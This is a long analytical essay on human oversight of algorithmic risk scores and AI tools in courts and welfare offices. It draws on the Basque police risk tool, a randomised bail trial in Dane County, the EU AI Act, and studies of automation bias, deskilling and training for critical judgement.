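At a threshold of 10, the tool identified 129 of the severe cases and missed 140. The developers called this a reasonable balance between detecting dangerous men and not labelling too many others as dangerous. Valdivia and colleagues object that missing a severe case is worse than wrongly labelling a man dangerous, since a missed case can end in a killing. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement about safety and liberty. A judge would normally make that judgement, but here the developers had made it before any case reached the court.

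A judge who wanted to treat the score like expert evidence would instead need to know what share of the men on each side of the threshold had committed severe violence. Of the 801 men below it, 140 had done so, or about 17 per cent. The share was 46 per cent among those above the threshold and 25 per cent among all 1,081 men. A low rating should therefore lower a judge's concern only slightly. "Low risk" also meant low compared with other men whose partners had gone to the police, and judges could easily mistake that for almost no risk.

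In a 2018 case, a woman whom the paper calls María reported her ex-husband, and the tool rated the risk as low. He had made no death threats, but he was following her and her daughter, walking around their house and ringing the entryphone. The questionnaire did not cover this kind of stalking. The judge noticed it in the report and considered the case high-risk. This required careful reading of the file and some experience of such men, but no technical skill.

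The judge whom the researchers interviewed had tried repeatedly, without success, to find out what the assessment was based on and why the score was low. Defence lawyers could use the low score to argue that even the police considered the risk low. In a later version, EPV-R, the software could fill in unanswered questions with averaged values. The report did not show when this had happened, so the judge could not tell a score based on twelve answers from one based on twenty.

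A published reply, *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025), disputes much of this. It objects that the error figures come from a pilot version, not from the 2010 revision or the system in use since May 2013, which has different thresholds and weights. It also objects that the criticism of courtroom practice relies on a single professional. It argues that research generally favours such tools over personal opinion, and that a temporary restraining order is a minor burden if it saves a life.

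The first objection is a strong reason not to quote the 52 per cent of missed cases as the current error rate, but it does not answer the complaint about missing information. If thresholds and weights have changed since the pilot, a judge has even more need to know which version produced the score. The two sides are closer on the remedy than their tone suggests. Valdivia and colleagues want judges to receive specific training on algorithms, and the reply also suggests training for judicial professionals, along with better risk reports.

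### A randomised trial in Dane County

Experiments in real courts are rare because people's liberty is at stake, but researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or to demand cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and nine factors about criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

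*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Whether the judge saw the assessment was decided at random. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's case counts.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge released on signature | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
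| Release recommended, judge demanded cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge and recommendation differed | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The assessment influenced the judge. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, which is more than chance would easily explain. But the judge did not rubber-stamp the recommendations, overriding about a quarter of them overall and nearly half of those for cash bail. The Spanish police officers overrode about 5 per cent.

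Measuring whether the decisions got better is difficult, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The random assignment solves part of this problem, because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases in each group, 160 people are released and offend when the judge has no assessment, and 150 when the judge has one. Then the assessment must have led the judge to demand bail from ten more would-be offenders. The same reasoning works for people who would have behaved well, so the researchers can calculate the difference in errors without knowing the total number of errors.

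They found that seeing the assessment made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy for any of the three risks. They also found no good evidence that it helped the judge pick the right recommendations to override.

Following the recommendations automatically would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made on missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because the assessment would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. The clinicians choosing antidepressants, by contrast, did not improve on the system alone. The judge may have done better partly because the formula is harsher, which is as much a policy choice as a failure of prediction. The comparison also counts needless bail and a missed offence as equally bad, so someone who fears violent crime much more than unnecessary detention could rank the judge and the formula differently.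 Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model also did worse than the judge, but results from models available in 2024 don't show how current ones would perform.

An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. If so, it widened an existing gender gap even though gender was not an input. The assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences. A dedicated oversight body like the one the Tilburg paper proposes could look for such shifts.

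The results come from one county and an instrument with only a few inputs. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, to compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment and the assessment alone. It also accounts for the written statements in which police explain their grounds for an arrest, which is sensible because they may contain much of the information that a judge has and the assessment lacks.

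### Who may train, monitor or correct a judge?

A welfare office can train its case handlers, read their logs and tell them to stop trusting a score, but a court president who told a judge how to treat a score in a pending case would be interfering with the decision. *The fully automated court decision is an illusion*, a commentary from the German legal-technology network RAILS, applies the same principle to software. It says that an algorithm's suggestion must not bind the judge, and that the court must not organise its work so that judges adopt suggestions automatically. It recommends training and suitable design to counter automation bias.

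Teaching judges how a tool works and how often it fails is hard to call interference, but telling them how much weight to give a score of 10 comes much closer to an instruction. One solution is for judges to run the training themselves. In Ireland, a committee of judges set up by the Chief Justice wrote the first formal guidance on AI for the judiciary, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks*, and Irish judges have also received training.

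Monitoring judges is more delicate because it can influence their decisions. Suppose a court's logs record one judge overriding a bail score in 24 per cent of cases and her colleagues in 5 per cent. The score might work badly for the kind of defendant she sees, so someone should look into the difference. But if the figure also appeared in her appraisal, she would have a reason to override less. A court could publish the rates by type of case and let only a panel of judges see the names. Article 74(8) of the AI Act reflects this concern to some extent by forbidding the authorities that enforce the Act to affect judicial independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

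Only a higher court can change a judgment. An administration can still correct or suspend the AI system, since it can withdraw a faulty tool from every courtroom without telling any judge how to decide.

A court administration can be the deployer, because buying the software, keeping the logs and suspending use when necessary do not decide a case. But it cannot take over the judge's freedom to override the system in an individual case. A justice ministry is a more awkward deployer because the state is a party to every criminal trial. A ministry that lowered the threshold of a bail score could influence thousands of decisions without instructing a judge. It would be safer for a judicial council, where one exists, to set the threshold.

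### When AI drafts the judgment

Generative AI is probably the kind of AI most judges will meet first. Judges can check some of its output very well without knowing anything about language models. If a draft cites a precedent, the judge can look it up and see whether it exists and says what the draft claims. Omissions are harder to detect, because a fluent draft that leaves out the defendant's best argument contains no visible error, and a judge who starts from the draft may never think of the argument.

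Drafting tools also reverse the usual order of work. Judges often discover that a result is wrong when they try to write reasons for it and cannot, and they lose that test if persuasive reasons are already on the screen. The Commission's examples suggest a safer order, in which the judge drafts first. A tool that compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed can qualify for an exemption, provided it does not suggest answers. This may also be better oversight than asking the judge to find the gaps in a machine's draft.

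Providers of general chatbots do not intend them for courts. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court that officially adopted a general chatbot to write the reasoning in its judgments could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation and the design of human oversight. If a judge uses one at home without telling the court, the court keeps no logs and does not know that the use needs oversight.

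The most detailed European guidance comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, issued guidelines on generative AI for courts in December 2025. Under the guidelines, only courts may exercise judicial power, people must always have effective access to a human judge, and courts should use tools that are tailored to judicial work and under public control. CEPEJ has since presented the guidelines to Spanish judges, emphasising traceability and effective human oversight (Council of Europe, *High-level discussion of the CEPEJ Guidelines*). In June 2026 it added a Model Technology Curriculum for Judges, listed on the Council of Europe's *Cyberjustice and AI* page.

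The 11-page Irish guidance requires judges' use of AI to be consistent with their duty to ensure the integrity and reliability of the legal research and analysis behind their decisions. That rule is easy to understand and to apply to a suspicious citation, because a judge can look up the precedent in a minute. Applying it to a risk score is harder, because a judge cannot find out how often the score has been wrong unless the court has kept track.

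## Should oversight mean technical skill or critical judgement?

A judge who can spot an invented precedent but doesn't know how often a risk score is wrong has only part of the competence oversight requires. Some scholars want overseers to understand the technology better, while others put more weight on asking whether an output is relevant and fair in the case at hand. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, reject the lone supervisor and want people to contest AI systems together.

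### The case for technical competence

According to Corrêa and colleagues, Veale and Edwards argued in 2018 that effective oversight under Article 22 of the GDPR requires a deep understanding of algorithms and their potential biases, as well as legal compliance. The best argument for this view is that people rarely look for an error they have never heard of. A case handler who doesn't know that a model can learn investigators' habits from old files has no reason to ask which districts the investigators used to visit. The handler may also accept a provider's assurance that it tested the model, without asking whether the test included anyone from the handler's city.

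Corrêa and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring adequate technical knowledge at every level of oversight, along with experience, education and training. On Verfassungsblog, Schwemer and Koivisto complain that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities". Their criticism may be a reason to train overseers much better, or to doubt that any training will be enough.

Technical competence can also mean knowing where a particular model fails, which people can learn without programming. A method that MIT News described in 2023 derives plain rules from examples, such as "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night", and builds exercises around them. In one exercise, users see a blurry picture of a highway at night and the model's prediction, then say whether the picture shows traffic lights. Those who get it wrong see the correct answer and how often people and the model are right about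 such pictures. A welfare office could teach "check the income data yourself if the claimant is self-employed" this way, once someone with more technical skill has found that weakness.

### The case for critical judgement

Supporters of critical judgement start from the claimant's case and ask whether the score is relevant to the legal question, whether the case is unusual, and whether the reasons for the decision would be sufficient without the score.

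In the welfare office, the legal question might be whether a claimant knowingly gave false information that affected their benefit. The fraud score only measures how closely the file resembles old files in which investigators recorded fraud. People easily lose sight of this difference, as the child-welfare study *Sibyl* (2021) found. In a simulation, teams of social workers decided how to respond to reports of possible maltreatment with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The score was based on how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, but a child can be in danger today and never be removed, for example because the family accepts help. The social workers were unsure how to use the score, and one team said that it did not know "enough of what the score means". A single sentence could have explained what the score predicted, but someone had to think to ask.

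A case is unusual if it contains an important fact that the model never received, as the foster carer's file described earlier did. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "critical use" for when people weigh a prediction against knowledge the model lacks.

The strongest reason not to define good oversight as agreeing with the model when it is right is that officials often have no agreed standard for what is right. *Training Towards Critical Use* points out that earlier research compared each decision with a known correct answer. In social work, criminal justice and healthcare, there is often no such answer that fits both what the model predicts and what the official is trying to achieve. An office that rewards social workers for predicting removals from home trains them to pursue the model's target, which may not be the purpose of the law.

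Handlers can hardly judge whether their own reasons would justify the decision without the score, but a colleague can test this by reading the file with the score hidden. If the colleague sees no grounds for stopping the benefit, the first handler probably relied on the score more than the written decision shows.

### Oversight as collective contestation

In earlier work, Tica and Santuber argued that overseeing real-time computer vision is technically impossible. With Costa Morais, they now propose that people ask what they "ought to contest together", and call contestation a democratic instrument.

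Santuber and colleagues draw on the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, who describes legal decisions as producing institutional facts, which hold because an institution has declared them. Examples are that two people are married or that a claimant committed fraud. People can dispute these facts because legal language is open to more than one interpretation. AI systems now help to produce such facts, but their outputs have the authority of statistics, so people tend to ask only whether they are accurate. Staff might argue about whether a claimant's score should be 83 or 60 without ever asking whether moving house often should make anyone a suspect. Santuber and colleagues conclude that efforts to make AI more accurate can backfire by making its outputs harder to contest.

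They also object to the role Article 14 gives the overseer. In their view, it reduces a person to an interchangeable "human unit" with a yes-or-no choice, cut off from the discussions in which people normally work out what a rule means. Meanwhile, everyone who developed the system can escape accountability. Following the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Yuk Hui, they add that people and machines shape each other, so nobody judges a system entirely from the outside. A handler who has worked with fraud scores for five years may have learned partly from those scores what a "suspicious file" looks like.

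An installation at the 2025 Ars Electronica festival in Linz, *HUMAN OVERS[A]IGHT: THE OPS ROOM*, let visitors experience a version of this argument. Its 33 LED screen modules showed police, military and surveillance footage while software searched it for things like weapons, armed officers and protests. Pressing one of the 34 red buttons might start object recognition or draw boxes around what the software had detected, but the artists had randomised which button did what. They provided no manual and no way to stop the system from doing harm. Gaps between the screens and overlapping layers of video kept visitors from seeing everything. The artists hoped the shared confusion would lead to discussion.

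On the festival's website, Tica and Santuber describe the room as an oversight department for high-risk AI, where people can reclaim their political agency "to stop or affect the system". The promise seems partly ironic, since no button stops the system.

The installation makes it easy to see how helpless a lone overseer is, but it doesn't show that collective contestation works. Visitors could not change a decision about a real person, and Santuber and colleagues report no measurements of what visitors learned. They also don't say who could start a collective challenge in a welfare office, or what would happen if claimants won the argument.

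Their point about accuracy is only partly right. An office may well defend a score more stubbornly if it is usually correct. But a more accurate model also flags fewer honest people, and good error figures help anyone who wants to contest a system. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after a comparison of flags across groups, which takes technical competence. Their criticism of Article 14 is stronger, because the article gives claimants no role in oversight. Other parts of the Act, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86, help claimants only as individuals.

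### What oversight is for

Corrêa and colleagues find three claims in the literature about how human oversight makes decisions fairer: it corrects errors and bias, it makes someone accountable, and it adds empathy. The second claim rests on AI systems having no legal personality, so nobody can hold one liable or make it compensate a victim. As an example of the third, they say a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks may learn that the student is looking after younger siblings and extend a deadline, while a system that applies fixed standards would penalise the student.

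Each purpose requires different abilities. Applied to the fraud score, they might look like this.

| Purpose | What the handler needs | What the office must add |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors and bias | Knowledge of benefit law and of typical mistakes in the data | Error rates for different groups, and someone who can calculate them |
| Accountability | The ability to give reasons, and real authority to decide | Clear tasks and a record of who decided what |
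| Sensitivity to individual circumstances | Critical judgement and a willingness to listen | Time, and rules that allow exceptions |

Technical competence is most useful for the first purpose, though a handler can correct many individual errors without it. Accountability depends more on power than on knowledge. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the Act may put a disproportionate burden on the appointed overseer, whom they call the last and weakest link in the chain. The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the office, whose role is mostly to carry them out. Better training does not solve the problem if a handler has to answer for a bad score but had no say in how it appears on the screen.

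For this reason, Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to talk before anyone uses the system. For example, an office might want its handlers to examine each file before they see the score, but it cannot require this if the software always displays the score first.

Empathy needs time above all, and the Act does not say how much time an overseer should get. Empathy is also hard to reconcile with the other purposes. Fairness, for example, usually means applying the same standards to everyone, so giving one student an extension can look like favouritism to another who has similar troubles but didn't mention them.

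### What each approach finds in the fraud score

Suppose the welfare office's records show fraud by 4 per cent of single parents and 2 per cent of other claimants. The model detects 80 per cent of the fraud in both groups, and one flag in four is correct in both. For every 10,000 claimants in each group, the model flags 1,280 single parents, 960 of them wrongly, and 640 other claimants, 480 of them wrongly.

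| | Single parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 200 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Honest but flagged | 960 | 480 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 4.9% |

One of the 960 honest single parents is a woman whose former partner still has his post sent to her flat. Her handler phones her, asks for the separation agreement and the former partner's new lease, and closes the case. The handler could not have cleared her using a table of error rates. But the handler could review cases this way for years without discovering that honest single parents are twice as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants.

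A statistician could find the doubled rate in an afternoon but could not decide whether it is acceptable. The provider would be right that a flag means the same in both groups, because one in four is correct, and a claimant would also be right that an honest single parent runs twice the risk of an investigation. Better programming cannot make the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the share of correct flags all equal in both groups, because that is mathematically impossible as long as the recorded fraud rates differ and the model makes mistakes.

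Somebody therefore has to decide whether the office should require a higher score before it investigates single parents, which would mean missing more of the fraud in that group. Under equality law, the test is typically whether a rule that disadvantages one group serves a legitimate aim, and whether a milder measure would do. To apply that test, the office has to weigh the money it recovers against the distress of 960 honest people. Interpreting the 4 per cent also takes critical judgement. Perhaps the rules on shared custody are so confusing that many parents fill in the form wrongly, and investigators record this as fraud.

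People who contest a system can raise questions that neither the handler nor the statistician has reason to ask. An association of single parents might object to investigators asking who stayed overnight, or argue that the city should simplify the form instead of scoring people who misunderstand it. But a campaign takes months, and a woman whose rent payment is frozen needs help this week. Parents with two jobs are also less likely to come to a public meeting than people with free evenings, so those with the most to lose may not be the ones who object most loudly.

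The office therefore needs both technical competence and critical judgement, but not everyone needs the same amount of each. Every handler needs practice in judging cases and needs to know a few figures, such as the one in four. A much deeper technical education makes sense for the few people who produce those figures. Single parents should be able to challenge whether the doubled rate is acceptable, since it harms them.

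### Is critical judgement too vague, or too open to prejudice?

It is easier for an auditor to check whether someone has passed a statistics exam than whether they think critically. An office could put "always question the output" on a training slide and claim to have met its duty.

One way to make critical judgement much less vague is to turn it into tasks that a supervisor can check. After deciding a case, a handler should be able to say what the score predicts, name any relevant fact that the model did not have, and give reasons for the decision that do not mention the score. However, handlers under pressure may start pasting the same answers into every file.

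Asking handlers how critical they are will not help much. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the students' ratings of their own AI skills and habits of thought did not predict how they used the language model or how well they did on the task. The workshop also barely changed these ratings, although the trained students worked differently. A questionnaire at the end of a course may therefore miss an improvement or show one that did not occur.

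Prejudice is a more serious objection. A handler who is free to treat a case as unusual may do so more readily for claimants who remind them of their own family, which would be a form of selective adherence. The handler may hear "I forgot to report the job" as an honest mistake from one person and an excuse from another. Schwemer and Koivisto warn that trusting humans without question can entrench flawed practices just because people created them, and can mean missing improvements that well-designed automation could bring.

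Taking discretion away from handlers would not remove bias, though, since the model is also biased and cannot recognise a foster carer. Requiring reasons makes some prejudice visible, but people can justify prejudiced decisions with reasons that each seem acceptable on their own. Handlers might accept the same excuse from one group twice as often as from another, and only a count would show this. So critical judgement has to be checked with statistics, which is a good argument against letting it replace technical competence.

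### Does technical training make people overconfident?

The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment who knew most about machine learning were slightly more confident and slightly less accurate. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI-generated videos, found that participants who reported higher AI literacy did better at the task but were also more overconfident. They tended to overestimate their results and their rank among participants, and to be too sure of their answers.

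However, these participants rated their own AI literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge will probably overrate their results too, with or without training. The study therefore shows that confidence is a poor guide to who should oversee a system, but it does not show that training causes overconfidence.

People who know only a little about AI may be most at risk of automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with somewhat more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study compares this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability. If the same is true of officials, a half-day introduction to AI could make cautious beginners overconfident.

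Some evidence also favours training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had more realistic views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The study concludes that training in decision-making and in AI specifically can reduce the risk. However, it did not isolate the effect of training, and future officers differ from the public in other ways, such as age. The study also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so a course that taught handlers only to be suspicious could lead them to reject good advice.

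A sensible precaution would be to let trainees discover their own mistakes. Handlers could judge twenty old files with scores, rate their confidence in each answer, and then see which scores had misled them. Unlike a lecture on neural networks, this exercise would give them a reason to be modest about their own judgement.

### Does judgement survive routine use of AI?

Critical judgement depends on experience, and AI may reduce the opportunities to gain it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that human oversight erodes the competence it requires. People keep their skills through practice, but once a system does the work, they only review the results. As the system improves, people hand over more work and become less able to notice its errors. In one of the article's examples, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted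 by AI may at some point lose the feel for what a contract has left out, which comes from drafting hundreds of them.

The article bases its urgency on benchmarks on which AI has gone from below expert level to well above it in a few years. Those results show that people have a reason to delegate, but they do not measure loss of skill. Measuring that requires studying people who worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

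The best-known evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. Afterwards, doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

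The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it.

But the comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the drop, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

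Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations in the study's second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which often happens when an unusually good period is followed by a normal one. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

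*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study in medicine with direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI. A Norwegian trial has since looked for skill loss and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

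| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Once researchers took patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination into account, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. Some inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change.

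Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore be temporary, ending some time after doctors stop using AI. It may have been a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, just as drivers who rely on a parking sensor may forget to look over their shoulder in a car without one.

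That would be only partly reassuring for a welfare office. Its handlers see scores every day, while the Polish doctors used AI on some days, and the handlers get no period without scores in which to recover their skills. Those hired after the system arrives may never have learned to judge a file without a score. Neither trial tested whether doctors got worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is the ability an overseer needs most. Knowledge of benefit law may also fade more slowly than the quick visual attention needed to find polyps.

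The World Economic Forum's article proposes that institutions require people who work with AI to practise regularly without it, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. In the welfare office, handlers could decide every tenth file before seeing the score. This would take extra time, but it would also show how often handlers and the model disagree when the model has not influenced them. The article also proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and calls for more "bridge actors", who understand what a model does and can explain it to elected bodies in terms of public accountability.

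Software design might also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 participants, reports that people relied less on a language-model assistant when they were given metacognitive feedback, which draws their attention to their own thinking. But the feedback did not make them significantly better at predicting how many questions they would solve in the final test. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

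### Teaching officials to question a score

Courses on AI for officials are much easier to find than evidence that such courses improve decisions. The closest thing to an evaluated curriculum in critical judgement is the training that Kawakami and colleagues tested in a randomised online experiment. Over a short period, participants with no experience in child protection repeatedly practised judging reports of maltreatment with the help of an AI prediction and with nothing at stake. Afterwards, they disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. They explained their decisions using details from the written case descriptions, which the model had not received.

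This suggests that people can learn critical judgement through practice, without studying how the model works. But the participants were not officials, and the experiment could not show whether the habit would last through months of real work. Similarity to experienced workers is also an imperfect measure of success, since those workers may share the same mistakes.

Staff can help decide what a course should teach. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a screening tool for reports of child maltreatment since 2016. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a project in which workers there help design training materials, including the learning goals, activities and measures of success. The project was still in progress more than five years after the tool's introduction, so the county had made thousands of decisions with it before anyone had settled what counted as using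 it well. Corrêa and colleagues would add lessons on psychological biases besides automation bias.

A welfare office could build a similar course from its own closed cases. Trainees would read a file with its score, write down what the score cannot reflect about the claimant, decide, and then compare their reasons with an experienced handler's. The office would need to choose the cases carefully, because if its experienced handlers have been too hard on single parents, trainees who learn to decide as they do will be too.

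## Who should do the checking, and how can it be tested?

Training can make a case handler a better judge of files, but it doesn't let the handler suspend the fraud score or see how it treats ten thousand other claimants. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that help to show what an office can expect of one person. In their view the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, so overseers are effective only if they meet all four:

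- **Causal power.** They can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them no such power, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** They can choose that action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted may not manage this, and neither may someone whose work is so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
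- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, and no prejudice or competing interest gets in the way.

### What one case handler can oversee

If the housing-benefit file scored 83 because the municipal register recorded one move twice, the handler may well meet all four conditions. The handler can find the mistake with a phone call, can close the file in the software, and gains nothing by leaving the error in place. But the handler has neither the knowledge nor the power to correct the doubled rate of wrong flags among honest single parents. An office therefore has to assess separately for each risk whether its overseer is effective.

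A case handler's self-control and intentions depend on the office as much as on the handler's character. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and correct unfair results from an AI system. These roles conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. A case handler has a similar conflict if the office expects forty files a day, because an hour spent on one doubtful score delays the others.

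Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but hardly covers fitting intentions. An office could train its handlers and let them override scores, yet still pay them a bonus for every euro they recover. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list of abilities in Article 14 includes interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input, where the handler found the mistake about the move.

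According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for dealing with a risk. It is therefore unfair to blame a handler for a pattern the handler could neither see nor change. If the head of the office had the figures and the power to suspend scoring, the head is morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that legal responsibility may be different.

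The conditions do not specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. That makes the conditions useful for finding gaps, but a court deciding whether an office broke the law will need a more definite threshold.

### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, such as one claimant's score. Systemic overseers look for problems across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

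One of its examples is software that transcribes applicants' video interviews and scores how well each person fits the job. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager sees a warning about sound quality and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers decide whether a reported difference is a fairness problem. Either the technician or the compliance officers can stop the scoring.

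In the welfare office, these roles might go to the case handler, a team leader with a monthly table of flags, and a lawyer, so that each has a task that fits what they can see and do. The case handler remains important. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

Dividing the work requires more staff, more reports and more waiting. A team leader who discovers a disparity in March may not get a legal opinion until May. The researchers filled in a template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, and found that it helped clarify who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether dividing the work reduces the number of errors that reach people.

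### When everyone relies on someone else

Filling in the template for the hiring example also showed that responsibility could become diffuse between two people who were both formally overseers. This could easily happen because the example leaves each person to decide when to intervene, based on their training, duties and discretion. The technician might warn the manager about low scores for non-native speakers and consider the matter dealt with. The manager might assume that the technician would have stopped the software if the problem were serious. Applicants would keep receiving unfair scores even though nobody had disobeyed an instruction.

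Giving everything to one person has the opposite risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

An office can reduce both risks by specifying who must act on each warning sign and by when. For example, if the false-positive rate for single parents has been more than 1.5 times the rate for other claimants for two quarters in a row, the team leader must suspend scoring within five working days unless the head of the office gives written reasons not to. Under such a rule, the office will sometimes suspend a good system because of a chance fluctuation. But both the office and any claimant who complains will know who should have acted.

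### Designing for distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that some overseers will lack competence or have bad incentives, and looks to democracy for remedies. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all imply some distrust of officials, and for that very reason they can give citizens grounds for trust. Laux distinguishes overseers who influence a decision before anyone makes it, such as a case handler, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals panel. The six principles that Laux proposes might look like this for a fraud score:

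| Principle | Possible use in a city |
|---|---|
| Justification | The city explains why it needs the score and shows that its overseers can do their job |
| Periodical mandates | A different auditor takes over every few years |
| Collective decisions | A panel decides whether to continue using the score |
| Limited powers for each institution | The department that runs the score does not audit it |
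| Accountability, including in court | Claimants can appeal, and someone answers for failed oversight |
| Transparency | The city publishes how oversight works and how well overseers perform |

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to have become dependent on the client, but also knows less about the system than their predecessor. Groups can make better decisions than individuals if their members bring different knowledge, but members can also amplify each other's mistakes. Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their judgement. So if the rule that two people must confirm a face match is meant to improve competence, it should require a third person.

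Laux expects the principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against a lack of competence. This limits their value to a welfare office, because three people who all misunderstand a score of 83 will not check it much better than one would. The panel also takes up three people's time.

### No approval, no algorithm

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often cannot provide the oversight that such policies require. The policies then, he argues, legitimise flawed algorithms by creating a false sense of security, and allow vendors and agencies to shift the blame to junior staff.

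Green therefore wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to write a report justifying both the algorithm and the proposed oversight, and could not use the algorithm until the report had received public review and approval. According to Laux, the report would need empirical evidence that the oversight works, if necessary from new experiments in which people use the algorithm. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to defend Robodebt's income averaging in public before it sent the first demand.

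Laux sees good reasons for this where there is a workable benchmark, such as avoiding injuries. Proving that overseers protect fundamental rights is harder, because people disagree about what a fair result is, and a detailed report can create an illusion of certainty.

The proposal would also delay useful systems. If a tool finds people who never claimed a benefit they are entitled to, every month of review costs them money. Approval can also become outdated, since a software update may change the errors that overseers have to find. The AI Act requires many public deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but unlike Green's proposal, it doesn't make use of the system depend on public approval.

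| Design | What it adds | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| One case handler | Knowledge of the claimant; a chance to prevent harm | Cannot see patterns; easy to blame |
| Three layers | Someone for each kind of error | Delays; each layer may rely on another |
| Institutionalised distrust | Protection against bad incentives | Staff time; rotation loses expertise |
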